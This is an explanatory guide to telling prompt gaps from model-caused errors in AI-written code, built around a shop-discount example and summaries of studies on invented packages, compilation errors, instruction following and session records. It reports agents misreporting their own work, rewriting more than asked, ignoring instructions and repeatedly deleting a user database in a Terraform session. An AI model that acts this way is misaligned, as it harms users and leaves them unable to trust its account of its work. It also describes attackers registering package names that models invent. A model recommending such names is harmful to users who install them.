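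The most common addition, in 57% of the rewrites, was detail about the algorithm. Some of it was information a programmer might need, such as the definition of an obscure number sequence, and some was advice on method, such as a reminder to search for a number's divisors only up to its square root. A competent programmer could work that out, so an error that the reminder fixes is model-caused. More detail doesn't always help. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) found that one model did slightly worse with the fullest descriptions than with 200-word summaries.

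These studies suggest the following checks.

1. Before rereading the prompt, write down everything you want the program to do. Then look for each item in the prompt. You are likely to find that at least one never left your head.
2. If you reported a bug, find the words that say what should happen instead. If you asked for a feature, find the words that say what it is for.
3. Check the form of each input and output. The shop's total could come back as 94.5, as "$94.50" or as 9,450 cents.
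4. Choose a few awkward inputs, such as an empty cart, an order of exactly $40 or a returned item with a negative price. Try to work out the right result using only the prompt.
5. Try to describe a different program that also fits your wording. For "10% off over $40", it is the program that discounts single items. Watch for words that have a technical meaning you didn't intend, such as "set" or "print".
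6. Look for the programming language, the versions, the complete error message and the code that the new part must fit. If one is missing, note whether the model could have looked it up.
7. Look through the rest of the conversation for other problems, and for instructions that you gave earlier and no longer want.
8. Cross out every gap that makes no difference to what the program does, and every piece of advice on method that a competent programmer wouldn't need.

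Anything left on the list is a possible cause of the error. The shop owner's request doesn't say what the $40 applies to, whether delivery counts, what form the total should take or what language the website uses. If the program charges $100.00 for the three items, only the first gap looks relevant. Even that gap may not have caused the error. DAPLab's agent had the word "orders" in its instructions and still applied the discount to single items, so the owner's model might have done the same with a better prompt.

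## Errors that no reading of the prompt would excuse

Suppose the shop owner's program charges $115.50 for the three items because it adds 10% instead of taking it off. No reasonable person would read "10% off over $40" as a surcharge, so the owner can rule out the request's gaps as the explanation without rewriting the prompt or running the model again.

### The every-reading test

The *every-reading test* checks whether the code is wrong under every reasonable reading of the request. If it is, a gap in the prompt doesn't explain the error. One input can be enough to show this. For the three items, a discount on the order gives $94.50 and a discount on single items gives $100.00, so a result of $115.50 is wrong under both readings. A result of $100.00 is correct under the second reading, so we can't tell from this test whether the gap caused the error.

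It is easy to overlook a reading of the prompt that would make an answer correct. If a 10% discount applies only to the part of a $105 order above $40, the customer saves $6.50 and pays $98.50, a total that otherwise looks like bad arithmetic.

The test also assumes that some program could satisfy the request. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 models 270 requests that no program could meet as written. One request named a JavaScript package, `dotenv-vault-lite`, that doesn't exist, and 16 of the models treated it as real. Their code is wrong under every reading of the prompt, but the false name came from the prompt. A competent programmer would have looked the name up and told the user, so both the prompt and the models are at fault. Across all 270 requests, 54% of the responses contained made-up material and 31% were refusals. The models date from 2023 to 2026,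 and all are open-weight (anyone can download them).

Even when the test rules out a gap in the prompt, different wording might have prevented the error. Dasu and colleagues worded their requests in ten ways. Models made things up in 64% of responses when the request began "For our internal docs, write a short example", but in only 43% when it began with the user saying they were learning the language. Neither opening adds a fact about the program. The difference of 21 percentage points is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 8 to 34) because each request appeared with only one opening. Still, if changing the tone of a request removes an error, that doesn't show the request lacked information.

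The table lists the kinds of error that usually fail every reading, and what to rule out first.

| Error | Example in the shop | What might still excuse the model |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't compile | A bracket is missing, so the file won't run | The prompt didn't name the language or version |
| Undeclared name | The code uses `$threshold` but never sets it | Another file, which the user left out, sets it |
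| Invented function or package | The code installs a discount package that nobody has published | The prompt named the package |
| Faulty logic | The program charges $115.50 | An unusual but reasonable reading |
| Broken instruction | The code rounds prices itself, although the prompt said to use the shop's rounding function | Another instruction made this one impossible to follow |

### Code that doesn't compile

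A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can run. It rejects code with missing or mismatched parts, regardless of what the user wanted the program to do.

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies 86,726 programs that didn't compile (52,669) or crashed (34,057). Seven models wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. The paper leaves out programs that ran but gave wrong results, because judging those requires knowing the intended behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into types, and its labels exactly matched human labels on 81% to 91% of a sample, depending on the language and the kind of failure.

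The most common compilation errors were simple. In C++, 57% of them were missing imports, meaning the program used something from a library without the line that loads it. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, used the number type `uint32_t` but left out the line that makes it available. In Java and Rust, 43% of compilation errors were type mismatches, such as combining an ordinary number with a special large-number object. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't give the chance that a program will fail.

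Undeclared variables made up 16% of the compilation errors in Java and 4% in Rust. Across all four languages, their share was 4% on the easiest problems and 9% on the second-hardest group. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to harder problems needing more variables and function calls, which the model has to keep consistent over a longer program. For missing imports, they suggest that the training data may include solutions from practice websites, where programmers can leave those lines out. They didn't test either explanation.

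The type of error also depends on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 571 C++ programs that didn't compile, 532 of them because of missing imports. Only one of the 102 such programs by gpt-oss-120b, the newest model in the study, failed for that reason. The study's seven models included none of the leading models of late 2026, so the figures don't show how often those models make such mistakes. A coding agent would see the compiler's message and could correct the code before the user saw it.

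The researchers tested the effect of telling the models to reason step by step before writing the code. The number of C++ compilation errors fell from 6,706 to 5,909. Missing imports dropped from 57% to 41% of the total, while calls to undeclared functions rose from 7% to 12.5%. Java crashes barely changed, going from 4,051 to 4,090. The instruction gave the models no new facts about the problems, so this is another case in which changing the prompt prevented errors that missing information had not caused. The instruction may help less with newer models that already reason before they answer.

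Fixing the visible error often exposed another. When the models received the test results and tried again, they fixed a missing import about 80% of the time, but only about 15% of the fixed programs then passed every test. The errors can also have different causes, so each needs its own test. For example, the shop's program might crash because of a missing bracket and, once the owner adds it, charge $100.00 because of the gap in the request.

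### Invented functions and packages

A *package* is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes write code that uses a package nobody has published, or that calls a function a real package doesn't have. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, which calls a function that doesn't exist in the NumPy package.

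Dasu and colleagues separate these inventions from ordinary bugs by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code while keeping everything it relies on. Adding one line fixes an undeclared variable, but the programmer has to replace an invented package because no edit to the code will make it work.

In the same study, 5% of responses to 91 solvable tasks contained something invented. The rate ranged from 0% for several models to 16% for CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023. MiniMax-M3, a 2026 model, did best on the impossible requests, but its code for a solvable task called methods that don't exist in Java's standard library.

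Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), checking the package names in 576,000 code samples from 16 models against the registries. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models such as CodeLlama. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five models from 2025 and early 2026. Invented packages made up 3.6% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package. Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript.

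The lowest rate of invented package names has hardly moved since 2024, although models have become far better at programming. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got many of their names by asking the models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took names only from code and install commands. The clearer change is that DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, now does about as well as the commercial ones. Small, older models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 39.2% for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged over four languages.

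Churilov's figures don't cover the stronger models released later in 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2. They also describe models answering from memory, whereas an agent that looks up packages or tries to install them may discover a false name on its own.

Models seem to invent these names partly by following familiar patterns. All five models invented the same 104 names, and more than half of these were one character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that tutorials often call a package by an informal name, and that models overextend naming conventions. For example, `@ember/service` looks like an installable package but is part of the larger Ember package. Some of the errors also recur consistently. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names reappeared in all ten repeats and 39% in none. Three of the four models they questioned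 could tell real names from their own invented ones more than 75% of the time, so a model may write a false name that it would reject if asked.

Looking a name up in the registry is a good first check, but it can flag correct names and miss wrong ones. A correct program may import a package under a different name from the one used to install it, such as `yaml` for PyYAML. After Churilov excluded such cases and made other corrections, every model's rate was about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of the paper.

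An invented package name may exist by the time the user looks it up. Willison (2024) describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models recommending a nonexistent package called `huggingface-cli` and published a harmless one under that name. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. An attacker could do the same with harmful code. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. The user therefore has to check both that the package exists and that it does what the code needs.

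### Faulty logic on a fully stated task

Code can compile, use only real packages and still contradict a clear request, as when Codex left out a requested step, subtracting 4 from one of the function's four inputs. Many of the crashes that Nogueira and colleagues collected also came from faulty logic. The most common type in C, C++ and Java was reading past the end or before the start of a list. One Java program crashed because a loop looked up the value two places back, which did not exist on the first pass.

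Some faulty logic never causes a crash. When a calculation produces a number too large for its type, Rust's checks stop the program, and such overflows accounted for 44% of the Rust crashes. In C, C++ or Java, the program usually continues with a wrong number.

Models sometimes get the logic wrong by giving a memorised answer to a similar problem. Dasu and colleagues slightly changed well-known exercises. One, for example, asked for the stretch of a list with the largest sum but allowed only stretches of even length, a condition the standard solution ignores. Models rarely gave memorised answers to the changed exercises. Only 5% of the responses counted as fabrications, a category that excludes ordinary bugs.

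Models can also misjudge what existing code does, which matters whenever they have to change it. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 questions about code from 13 open-source projects. The questions came from code review comments and were reworded to be unambiguous. Twenty models, mostly from 2025, answered each question three times. Three of the researchers graded the answers by hand, deducting more for false statements than for omissions.

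The average score was 60%. Grok 4 did best with 69%, followed closely by Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. No model gave a fully correct answer in all three trials for more than two of the 15 questions. On average, models made false statements in their answers to 58% of the questions.

The figure for false statements is the better evidence of model-caused error, because an incomplete answer may only reflect a difference over how much detail the question called for. One question asked whether it mattered that a C++ program looked up a value with `at` instead of square brackets. To get full marks, an answer had to explain that square brackets wouldn't work in that function and that the program would never look up a missing entry. A user might be content with the first point alone, but an answer claiming that `at` and square brackets were interchangeable would be wrong however much detail the user wanted.

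Fifteen questions are too few to rank the top models reliably, and the study has no scores for the leading models of late 2026. The models did somewhat worse on questions about a project's own code (55%) than on those about libraries (64%), perhaps because their training data contained more about the libraries. An agent could answer questions about what the code does by running it.

### Broken instructions

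Breaking an instruction can be evidence of a model's limits only if it is clear what counts as breaking it. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses rules narrow enough that someone can tell from the record of a run whether the agent followed them. Replacing "keep functions short" with "no function longer than 30 lines", for example, removes the ambiguity about what counts as short.

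*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) measured how often models follow such rules. In the main experiment, one model wrote a design document, a second wrote the code from it and a third checked the code. Each task came with six instructions, two of which went against the way models usually write that kind of program. In 247 runs, the code followed 99.8% of the ordinary instructions and 90.5% of the unconventional ones. Whether the instructions were full sentences, short phrases or compact tags made no measurable difference.

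Most of the failures came from two web-design tasks. The instructions said to keep the styling in separate files called CSS Modules, or not to write it directly into the page elements, and the code broke these rules in 36 of 42 runs. Tang attributes this to default habits that compete with the instruction. A further experiment with Claude Opus gave similar evidence outside web design. The model was told not to use Python's `urllib` library. In all nine runs, it wrote the network connection without the library but used `urllib.parse` to split up web addresses. It never broke the other seven rules that went against its habits, which included a ban on Python's usual logging tool.

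Five of the failures to follow instructions in the main experiment came from a contradictory prompt. It required both CSS Modules, which need a separate file, and a single file of code. No program could satisfy both requirements, although the model could have pointed out the conflict.

Tang also reports that models state an instruction correctly in a plan and then break it in the code, but the evidence is thin. The most striking case involved a DeepSeek model, but Tang discarded those results after finding that a platform fault had made all 18 output files identical. The main remaining evidence is that Claude Opus was too lenient as a checker, judging that the code followed 96.3% of the instructions when the true figure was 95.0%.

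A smaller experiment gives some indirect support. When Claude Opus wrote the code, it followed 94.4% of the instructions whether it saw them directly or saw only the design document. The documents had apparently preserved the instructions, so the failures probably arose when the model turned the plan into code. There were only about a dozen runs of each kind, and Tang's tests predate the models released after April 2026. Still, if the plan in a particular case repeats the instruction correctly and the code breaks it, unclear wording is an unlikely cause of that failure.

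Similar failures occur in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) compared the instruction files in these projects with the changes that coding agents made. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they almost never followed. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests agents over several rounds of requests, found that they have particular trouble with exact numerical limits. They also became less likely to follow instructions from the user's messages as the session went on, but their compliance with rules in the project's files declined much less. Ignoring a rule from an early message is still an error unless a later message replaced the rule.

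## Assigning a cause from the record of a session

When a wrong result fits one reasonable reading of the request, as the shop's $100.00 total does, the record of the session may help identify the cause. A chatbot's record contains the user's messages and the model's answers. An agent's record usually also lists the files it opened, the commands it ran and their output.

The owner can see from the session record what information the model had. If the agent opened a file that stated the discount rule and still discounted a single item, it had the fact the prompt left out, so the model caused the error. If no file mentions the rule, the gap in the request is the most likely cause, but the record can't confirm this because nobody ran the prompt with the rule added in that session.

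Anyone who assigns a cause by reading the record is therefore guessing what would have happened in a run that never took place. Several research teams have made such guesses for hundreds or thousands of failures.

### Watching 26 people build a web page

Tie and colleagues watched 21 students and five professional developers copy a web page with ChatGPT's help. The students used GPT-4 and the developers used GPT-4o. The page had 13 parts, including a profile picture, a table and a form with a pop-up. Participants thought aloud, shared their screens and had no time limit. They got no training in writing prompts, because the researchers wanted to see ordinary use.

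The researchers treated each prompt and its answer as one unit and judged the answer by what the participant did with it. An answer was helpful if the participant left its code in the page. It was a failure if the participant kept only part of the code, needed extra work to use it or threw it out. The study found 92 failures, but some of those answers may have been right, because a correct answer that a beginner couldn't apply also counted as a failure.

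To find the cause of each failure, two researchers compared the conversations with the recordings and with what participants said. They assigned a failure to the user if missing requirements, ambiguous instructions or the user's own actions came directly before it. They assigned it to ChatGPT if the prompt specified the task well enough but the answer was wrong, incomplete or inconsistent with the prompt. If both applied, they labelled the failure *interactional*. When a prompt worked in one conversation but a similar prompt failed in another, they searched the earlier messages for the difference.

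This produced five user causes and seven ChatGPT causes.

| Side | Cause | What happened | Cases with GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Cases with GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Vague prompt | The question was too general for the task | 22 | 5 |
| User | Overly complex task | The user asked for more than ChatGPT could do | 14 | 2 |
| User | Trouble describing the need | The user lacked the words or the knowledge | 11 | 4 |
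| User | Skimmed answer | The user missed a key detail in the answer | 5 | 4 |
| User | Accidental change | The user altered the code without meaning to | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | Poor code localization | The answer didn't show where the code had changed | 21 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | Lost context | ChatGPT didn't use relevant earlier messages | 18 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | Weak help with files | The guidance on handling files was poor | 16 | 4 |
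| ChatGPT | Ignored instructions | ChatGPT didn't follow an explicit instruction | 16 | 12 |
| ChatGPT | Ignored expertise | The answer was too advanced for the user | 15 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | Lack of code validation | ChatGPT gave wrong or conflicting code without checking it | 9 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | No visual output | ChatGPT couldn't show or check how the page would look | 4 | 2 |

The paper's table has no totals, but its counts for GPT-4 and GPT-4o add up to 54 causes attributed to users and 99 to ChatGPT. The sum exceeds the 92 failures reported in the text because one failure could have several causes. The number of failures is itself uncertain, since the table's caption mentions 49 unique cases. The counts are safer to use than the percentages beside them, which are inconsistent. For GPT-5.1, for example, four cases appear as 10% in one row and 7.5% in another.

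Only 33 of the 54 user causes are gaps in the prompt, either vague prompts or cases in which the user had trouble describing the need, so it would be wrong to conclude that ChatGPT caused about two thirds of the errors. One student asked "How do I create a webpage in HTML?", which gave ChatGPT no information about the page. A user who asks for too much at once, however, may have stated every requirement. If so, the model caused the error, since a more capable model could have done the work. Skimming and accidental changes happen after the prompt. One student broke a page by renaming a file without realising that ChatGPT's code depended on the name.

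The ChatGPT causes are just as mixed. Ignored instructions, lost context and lack of code validation are the clearest model-caused errors, and they account for 43 of the 99. Weak help with files included some real bugs, such as calling one file both `style.css` and `styles.css` in the same conversation. Other causes have more to do with how ChatGPT presented its code. One student asked how to change text size and got an advanced technique that could have worked, although a one-line rule would have been enough. A student with similar experience got a much simpler solution.

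Some failures show signs of both a model limit and an insufficient prompt. Two students called sections of the page "blocks". ChatGPT misunderstood the word and wrote unrelated code without asking what they meant. The students' wording was unclear, but a competent programmer might have asked, so this looks like a joint error. Tie and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are interpretive and that they didn't isolate the causes by experiment.

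Experienced users also had trouble telling the causes apart. P29, a developer with more than five years' experience, changed the prompts, saw no change in the answers and said, "I don't know if it's a problem with my prompts or with ChatGPT." Either could explain an unchanged answer, because rewording alone doesn't supply missing information, and a model that ignores instructions may ignore the new wording too. Participants rephrased a prompt without new context 25 times and added code or details 16 times. Only the answers that followed an addition provide much evidence about whether information was missing.

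### The same task with GPT-5.1

The researchers later repeated the study with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, and six developers who each had more than five years' experience. GPT-5.1 could produce a close copy of the page from a screenshot with very little prompting. But when developers then asked for a small change, the model often rewrote large parts of the code, and sometimes it reported changes it hadn't made.

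All 12 causes appeared again. Users accounted for 16 of the 45 instances and ChatGPT for 29, or 64%, compared with 65% in the original study. The mix of causes was different, however. Ignored instructions made up 12 of the 45 instances, compared with 16 of 153 before, while poor code localization fell from 21 of 153 to two of 45.

The nearly identical shares are weak evidence that nothing has changed. The researchers reused their original list of causes, so they were likely to find the same ones. Six people also produce few cases, and the original participants were mostly students. The shift towards ignored instructions is more informative, because it suggests that when the first draft is better, more of the remaining failures occur during later rounds of correction.

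### Causes in 20,574 sessions with coding agents

Watching people one at a time limits how many sessions a study can cover. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, instead had GPT-5.4 read the records of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat collection supplied 5,785 of the sessions, and the rest came from developers who had published their chat histories using a tool called SpecStory.

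GPT-5.4 first looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and quoted the messages that showed it. A second pass rejected claims that the quotations didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. In many rejected episodes, GPT-5.4 had criticised the agent for something the developer never complained about. In others, it had relied on facts outside the record, such as assuming that an agent hadn't edited a file because the chat didn't show the edit. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

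GPT-5.4 then assigned one or two causes to each episode. The table shows each cause's share for all sessions, for those in a code editor, and for those in a terminal, where the developer types commands.

| Cause | Definition | All | Editor | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow an instruction | The agent broke a clear instruction, and no more specific cause explains why | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
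| Cannot determine | The record doesn't reveal the cause | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Underspecified instruction | The request left a gap, and the agent filled it wrongly | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Premature action | The agent acted before looking at enough of the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Scope overreach | The agent knowingly did more than the developer asked | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
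| Context loss | The agent contradicted something settled earlier | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Default overrides preference | The agent followed its usual practice against a stated wish | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

In one episode, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. The request fit both continuous scrolling and separate pages, so its ambiguity contributed to the error. The agent could also have asked which one the developer wanted, although Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns in SWE-chat.

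The largest category is weaker evidence about causes than its name suggests, because GPT-5.4 chose it when an agent had broken a clear instruction and no other explanation fitted. The quotations directly supported 94% of these labels, which is good evidence that the agents broke the instructions but little evidence of why.

The record was least informative about faulty code. When the agent attempted the right task but wrote incorrect code, almost half of the causes were recorded as "cannot determine". A wrong diagnosis can be just as hard to explain. In one session, a developer pasted in build errors that named certain files. The agent replied that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed outdated settings, but the next build failed on the same files. The quoted messages don't show whether the agent had looked for the files before it replied.

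Leaving out the undetermined episodes raises the share of underspecified instructions to 21% and the share of broken instructions to 50%. This assumes that the undetermined episodes have the same mix of causes as the others, which is unlikely because so many of them involve faulty code. The shares also vary with where people work. Broken instructions were much more common in the terminal than in the editor, but the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the terminal itself may not be the reason.

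### Failures that nobody complained about

Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer visibly pushed back, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. This rule keeps GPT-5.4 from recording complaints that no developer made, but it makes the shares depend on what people complain about.

Suppose a shop's sessions contain 50 errors from gaps in requests and 50 from instructions the agent ignored. If the owner complains about 10 of the first group and 40 of the second, ignored instructions will account for 80% of the recorded errors, although they caused only half of all errors. Such a difference is plausible because people are likely to object when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may not notice when it interprets a request differently from how they meant it.

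The rejected episodes give some idea of how much the rule removes. In a fifth of them, about 2,700, GPT-5.4 had flagged the agent as misreading the developer's intention, but the quotations contained no correction. Some of those flags were probably wrong. Others may have marked real misreadings that the developer accepted, fixed by hand or never discovered.

The rule also misses small coding errors, because a developer can fix them in the editor without mentioning them in the chat. Baumann and colleagues found that users left about 30% of the code that agents wrote out of the saved project, which means that users often reject an agent's work outside the chat. The reason may not appear in the conversation, and the code may not have been faulty.

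Counting complaints can also overstate how often a model fails. Users in SWE-chat objected or interrupted in about half of all turns, yet a model judge rated the success of 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100. Many corrections are a normal part of refining a program. SWE-chat classifies users by their behaviour in each session, and the most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects details. A "vague requester" leaves decisions to the agent, and a "mind changer" changes the goal during the session. When a mind changer objects to a program, it may do exactly what they asked for earlier.

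The 15.36% is the share of underspecified instructions among breakdowns that drew a visible complaint, in sessions that developers had chosen to make public. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often gaps in prompts cause errors.

### Disagreement between readers

Two researchers independently assigned causes to 100 of the episodes and agreed on 65% of them. They agreed 92% of the time on whether the record showed that the problem had been solved. Agreement on causes was low partly because both researchers had to choose exactly the same label or pair of labels. But some agreement happens by chance, and two people who picked causes at random, in roughly the proportions GPT-5.4 found, would agree about a quarter of the time.

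The researchers discussed their disagreements and settled on a final answer for each episode. GPT-5.4 chose the same cause as the researchers in 72% of cases. In another test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on the cause in 60% of cases, close to the rate of agreement between the two people. Using a different strong model to read the sessions therefore doesn't remove the difficulty.

A serious case involving Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services, shows how two readers might differ on the cause. The agent repeatedly changed the settings for a database of user accounts in ways that deleted it or threatened to delete it. GPT-5.4 labelled this a failure to follow an instruction, but its summary says the agent should have inferred that the data needed protecting once the loss became visible. If the developer hadn't mentioned the data at the start, another reader could blame the first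 deletion on premature action or an underspecified request. The next attempt is much harder to excuse because it came after an angry complaint about the deletion.

With error rates this high, small differences between causes mean little, so premature action (11%) and scope overreach (9%) could easily swap ranks. Broken instructions outnumber underspecified ones by more than two to one, so their order is more reliable, but only for failures that people complained about.

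The record also rarely shows whether a correction worked. Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In the others, a reader can see the developer supply a missing fact or repeat an instruction but not the result, which would have been the best evidence of the cause.

### When the full requirement is known

Someone reading the record of a real session has to infer what the user wanted. In benchmarks with a simulated user, the researchers have the full list of requirements. They can check whether the agent received a particular requirement and, if it did, whether the agent forgot it, misread it, or tried and failed to meet it.

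*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) turned 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks into conversations. A language model played the user, in a style based on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers. The model was given the whole task but began with a short, vague request. As the agent worked, the simulated user inspected the code and mentioned further requirements one at a time. Hidden tests then graded the final program.

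The researchers examined 287 failed runs, and GPT-5.5 gave each one any of five labels that applied.

- *Technical bug*: the agent had the requirement and understood it, but the code was wrong. In one run, a counter that should have recorded the amount of data sent stayed at zero.
- *Forgotten requirement*: the user stated it earlier, but the agent never carried it out. One user asked for a notification whenever a program lost its place in a queue. The agent added a new way for this to happen but didn't send the notification.
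- *Misinterpretation*: the agent misunderstood the requirement or made an assumption instead of asking. One agent treated a whole collection of errors as a single error.
- *Missing requirement*: the user never mentioned it. One user described a function with two inputs, but the tests also called it with only one.
- *Regression*: a new request led the agent to break something that had worked.

Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, misinterpretations about 14%, missing requirements about 12%, and regressions the rest. So most of the labels concern information the agent had received, even though the conversations were designed to begin vaguely.

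The "never told" label doesn't separate cleanly from the others. Raghavendra and colleagues treat missing requirements as probably the simulated user's fault. But one of the five models, Kimi K2.6, usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could say anything more. When an agent ends the conversation that early, the missing requirements are partly its own fault. Some technical bugs may also be faults in the tests, because a third of the tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro, and OpenAI judged about 30% of that benchmark to be broken. GPT-5.5, which assigned the labels, was also one of the models under test.

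### Telling a complaint from a new request

In a real session, it can be hard to tell whether a message reports an error or asks for something new. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, used automatic tests to decide. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks that grow in stages. In one task, involving the drawing program Excalidraw, the user adds a requirement by first asking for connecting lines to move with the shapes they join. If the user later says that a line has stayed in its old place, the message reports a failure to meet that requirement.

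The benchmark tests the program before each new request and leaves out any requirement the program already meets, so we can compare what agents achieve before and after they receive a fact. Among tasks with at least one requirement that depended on later information, none of the 540 first deliveries met the final target. Once agents received such a requirement, they met it on the first response in 77.3% of cases. The first figure covers whole tasks and the second covers single requirements, but together they show that an agent can look incapable at the start merely because it lacks a fact.

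Feng and colleagues also labelled 147 later requirements by what the agent could have known in advance. For 85, the agent needed new information from the user or a discovery that hadn't yet been made. For just 16, the earlier messages supported both the need and the exact behaviour well enough that acting early would have been low-risk. The rest fell in between.

The researchers assigned a main cause to each of the 263 runs that still failed after all the requests and up to two rounds of correction per stage. They chose the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the final failure. The most common cause was incorrect behaviour in the right part of the program (70 runs), followed by code that wouldn't build or run (69). In another 57 runs, the agent wrote the feature but didn't connect it to the part of the program that people use. Only 13 runs failed mainly because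 the agent left out something the user had stated.

The experiment covered 12 models released or updated between July and September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, so it is more recent than the other studies. Its results can also help show whether a prompt was sufficient, because other models attempted the same task. GPT-6 Astra failed a task involving Socket.IO, a communication library, because it confused a worker process with the number that identifies it. Eight of the other 11 models passed, so a gap in the requirements is an unlikely explanation. This check wasn't available for 108 of the failed runs, because no model had solved the task.

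The table compares the four sets of causes. The matches are approximate, because the teams defined their categories independently.

| What went wrong | Tie and colleagues, older models | Tang and colleagues | Raghavendra and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user never stated it clearly | 22% | 15% | About 12% | No such category |
| The user stated it, and the model forgot or ignored it | 22% | Up to 43% | About a third | 5% |
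| The model misread it | No separate category | No separate category | About 14% | Part of "incorrect behaviour" (27%) |
| The model understood it but wrote faulty code | 6% | No separate category | About a third, plus regressions | About two thirds |
| The reader couldn't tell | No such category | 27% | No such category | No such category |

The figures vary so much partly because the studies count different things. Forgotten requirements make up about a third of the labels in SWE-INTERACT but only 5% of the main causes in FeatureLoop. One likely reason is that FeatureLoop reports failures back to the agent, so an agent that forgets a requirement often gets a reminder. Another is that SWE-INTERACT allows several labels per run, while FeatureLoop counts only the earliest mistake.

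The two benchmarks also give opposite results on whether it helps to state everything at the start. In SWE-INTERACT, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it received all the requirements at once and 26.7% when they emerged in conversation. In FeatureLoop, the 12 models solved 40.3% of the tasks with everything stated at once, 51.6% with requests in stages and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. FeatureLoop's automatic tests reliably report missing behaviour to the agent, and each new request gives it another chance to work on the program. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated user has to notice what is missing, and the agent may submit before the user has mentioned all of it. The way a model receives information can therefore affect the result even when the requirements are the same.

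### Reading one session

A user can apply the same distinctions to a single record. Suppose the shop owner asks for "10% off over $40" and explains in the third message that the $40 means the order total. Two messages later, the owner asks for free delivery, and the agent rewrites the file so that the discount applies to single items. The full record shows that the agent had been given the rule and later failed to follow it. Someone who compared only the first message with the final program would blame the vague request instead.

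The owner should start with one requirement the program fails to meet and find where it first appears, whether in a message, an instruction file or a file the agent opened. If it appears nowhere before the error, the model never received it. The owner should then check whether the agent stopped early or skipped a file that would have supplied the requirement.

If the requirement does appear, the next step is to find out what the agent did with it. A plan that describes the wrong behaviour suggests that the agent misread the requirement. If the plan is right and the code is wrong, the agent probably understood the requirement but failed to carry it out. If an earlier version of the program met the requirement, a later edit broke it. The owner should check these points against the edits and command output, because agents often misreport their own work. Tang and colleagues found such misreports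 in 22.58% of the episodes they studied.

The earliest mistake deserves the most attention, since later ones may follow from it. In one FeatureLoop run, Grok 4.6 repaired its first version of a chat program and then introduced an error that stopped the program from running properly. It added features for four more stages without fixing that error. Someone who read only the last exchange would think the model couldn't build the latest feature.

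Sometimes the record contains the exact requirement but doesn't show why the code doesn't meet it. Other times the requirement is missing, and there is no way to tell whether stating it would have helped. In both cases the owner should write "undetermined", as GPT-5.4 did for more than a quarter of its episodes, and keep the original prompt and files so that the request can be run again.

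## Supplying the missing information and running again

The shop owner can test whether the missing word "orders" caused the $100.00 total by giving the same model the original prompt and the completed one several times each and comparing the programs. If the total disappears only when the prompt contains "orders", the missing word was part of the cause.

### Setting up the comparison

Any change to a prompt can change the program the model writes, even if the change adds no information. The test therefore needs a third version of the prompt, besides the original and the completed one, that rewords the original without adding the missing information.

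| Version | Text | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% off over $40 | |
| Reworded | Give a 10% discount over $40 | Nothing |
| Completed | 10% off orders over $40 | What the $40 applies to |
| Hint (don't use) | Add up the prices, and if the sum is over $40, multiply it by 0.9 | What the $40 applies to, and how to write the program |

If rewording the prompt without adding the missing information works as well as adding it, the lack of that information probably didn't cause the failure. A hint that supplies both the missing information and part of the solution is useless for diagnosis, because if the model then succeeds, the user can't tell which one it needed.

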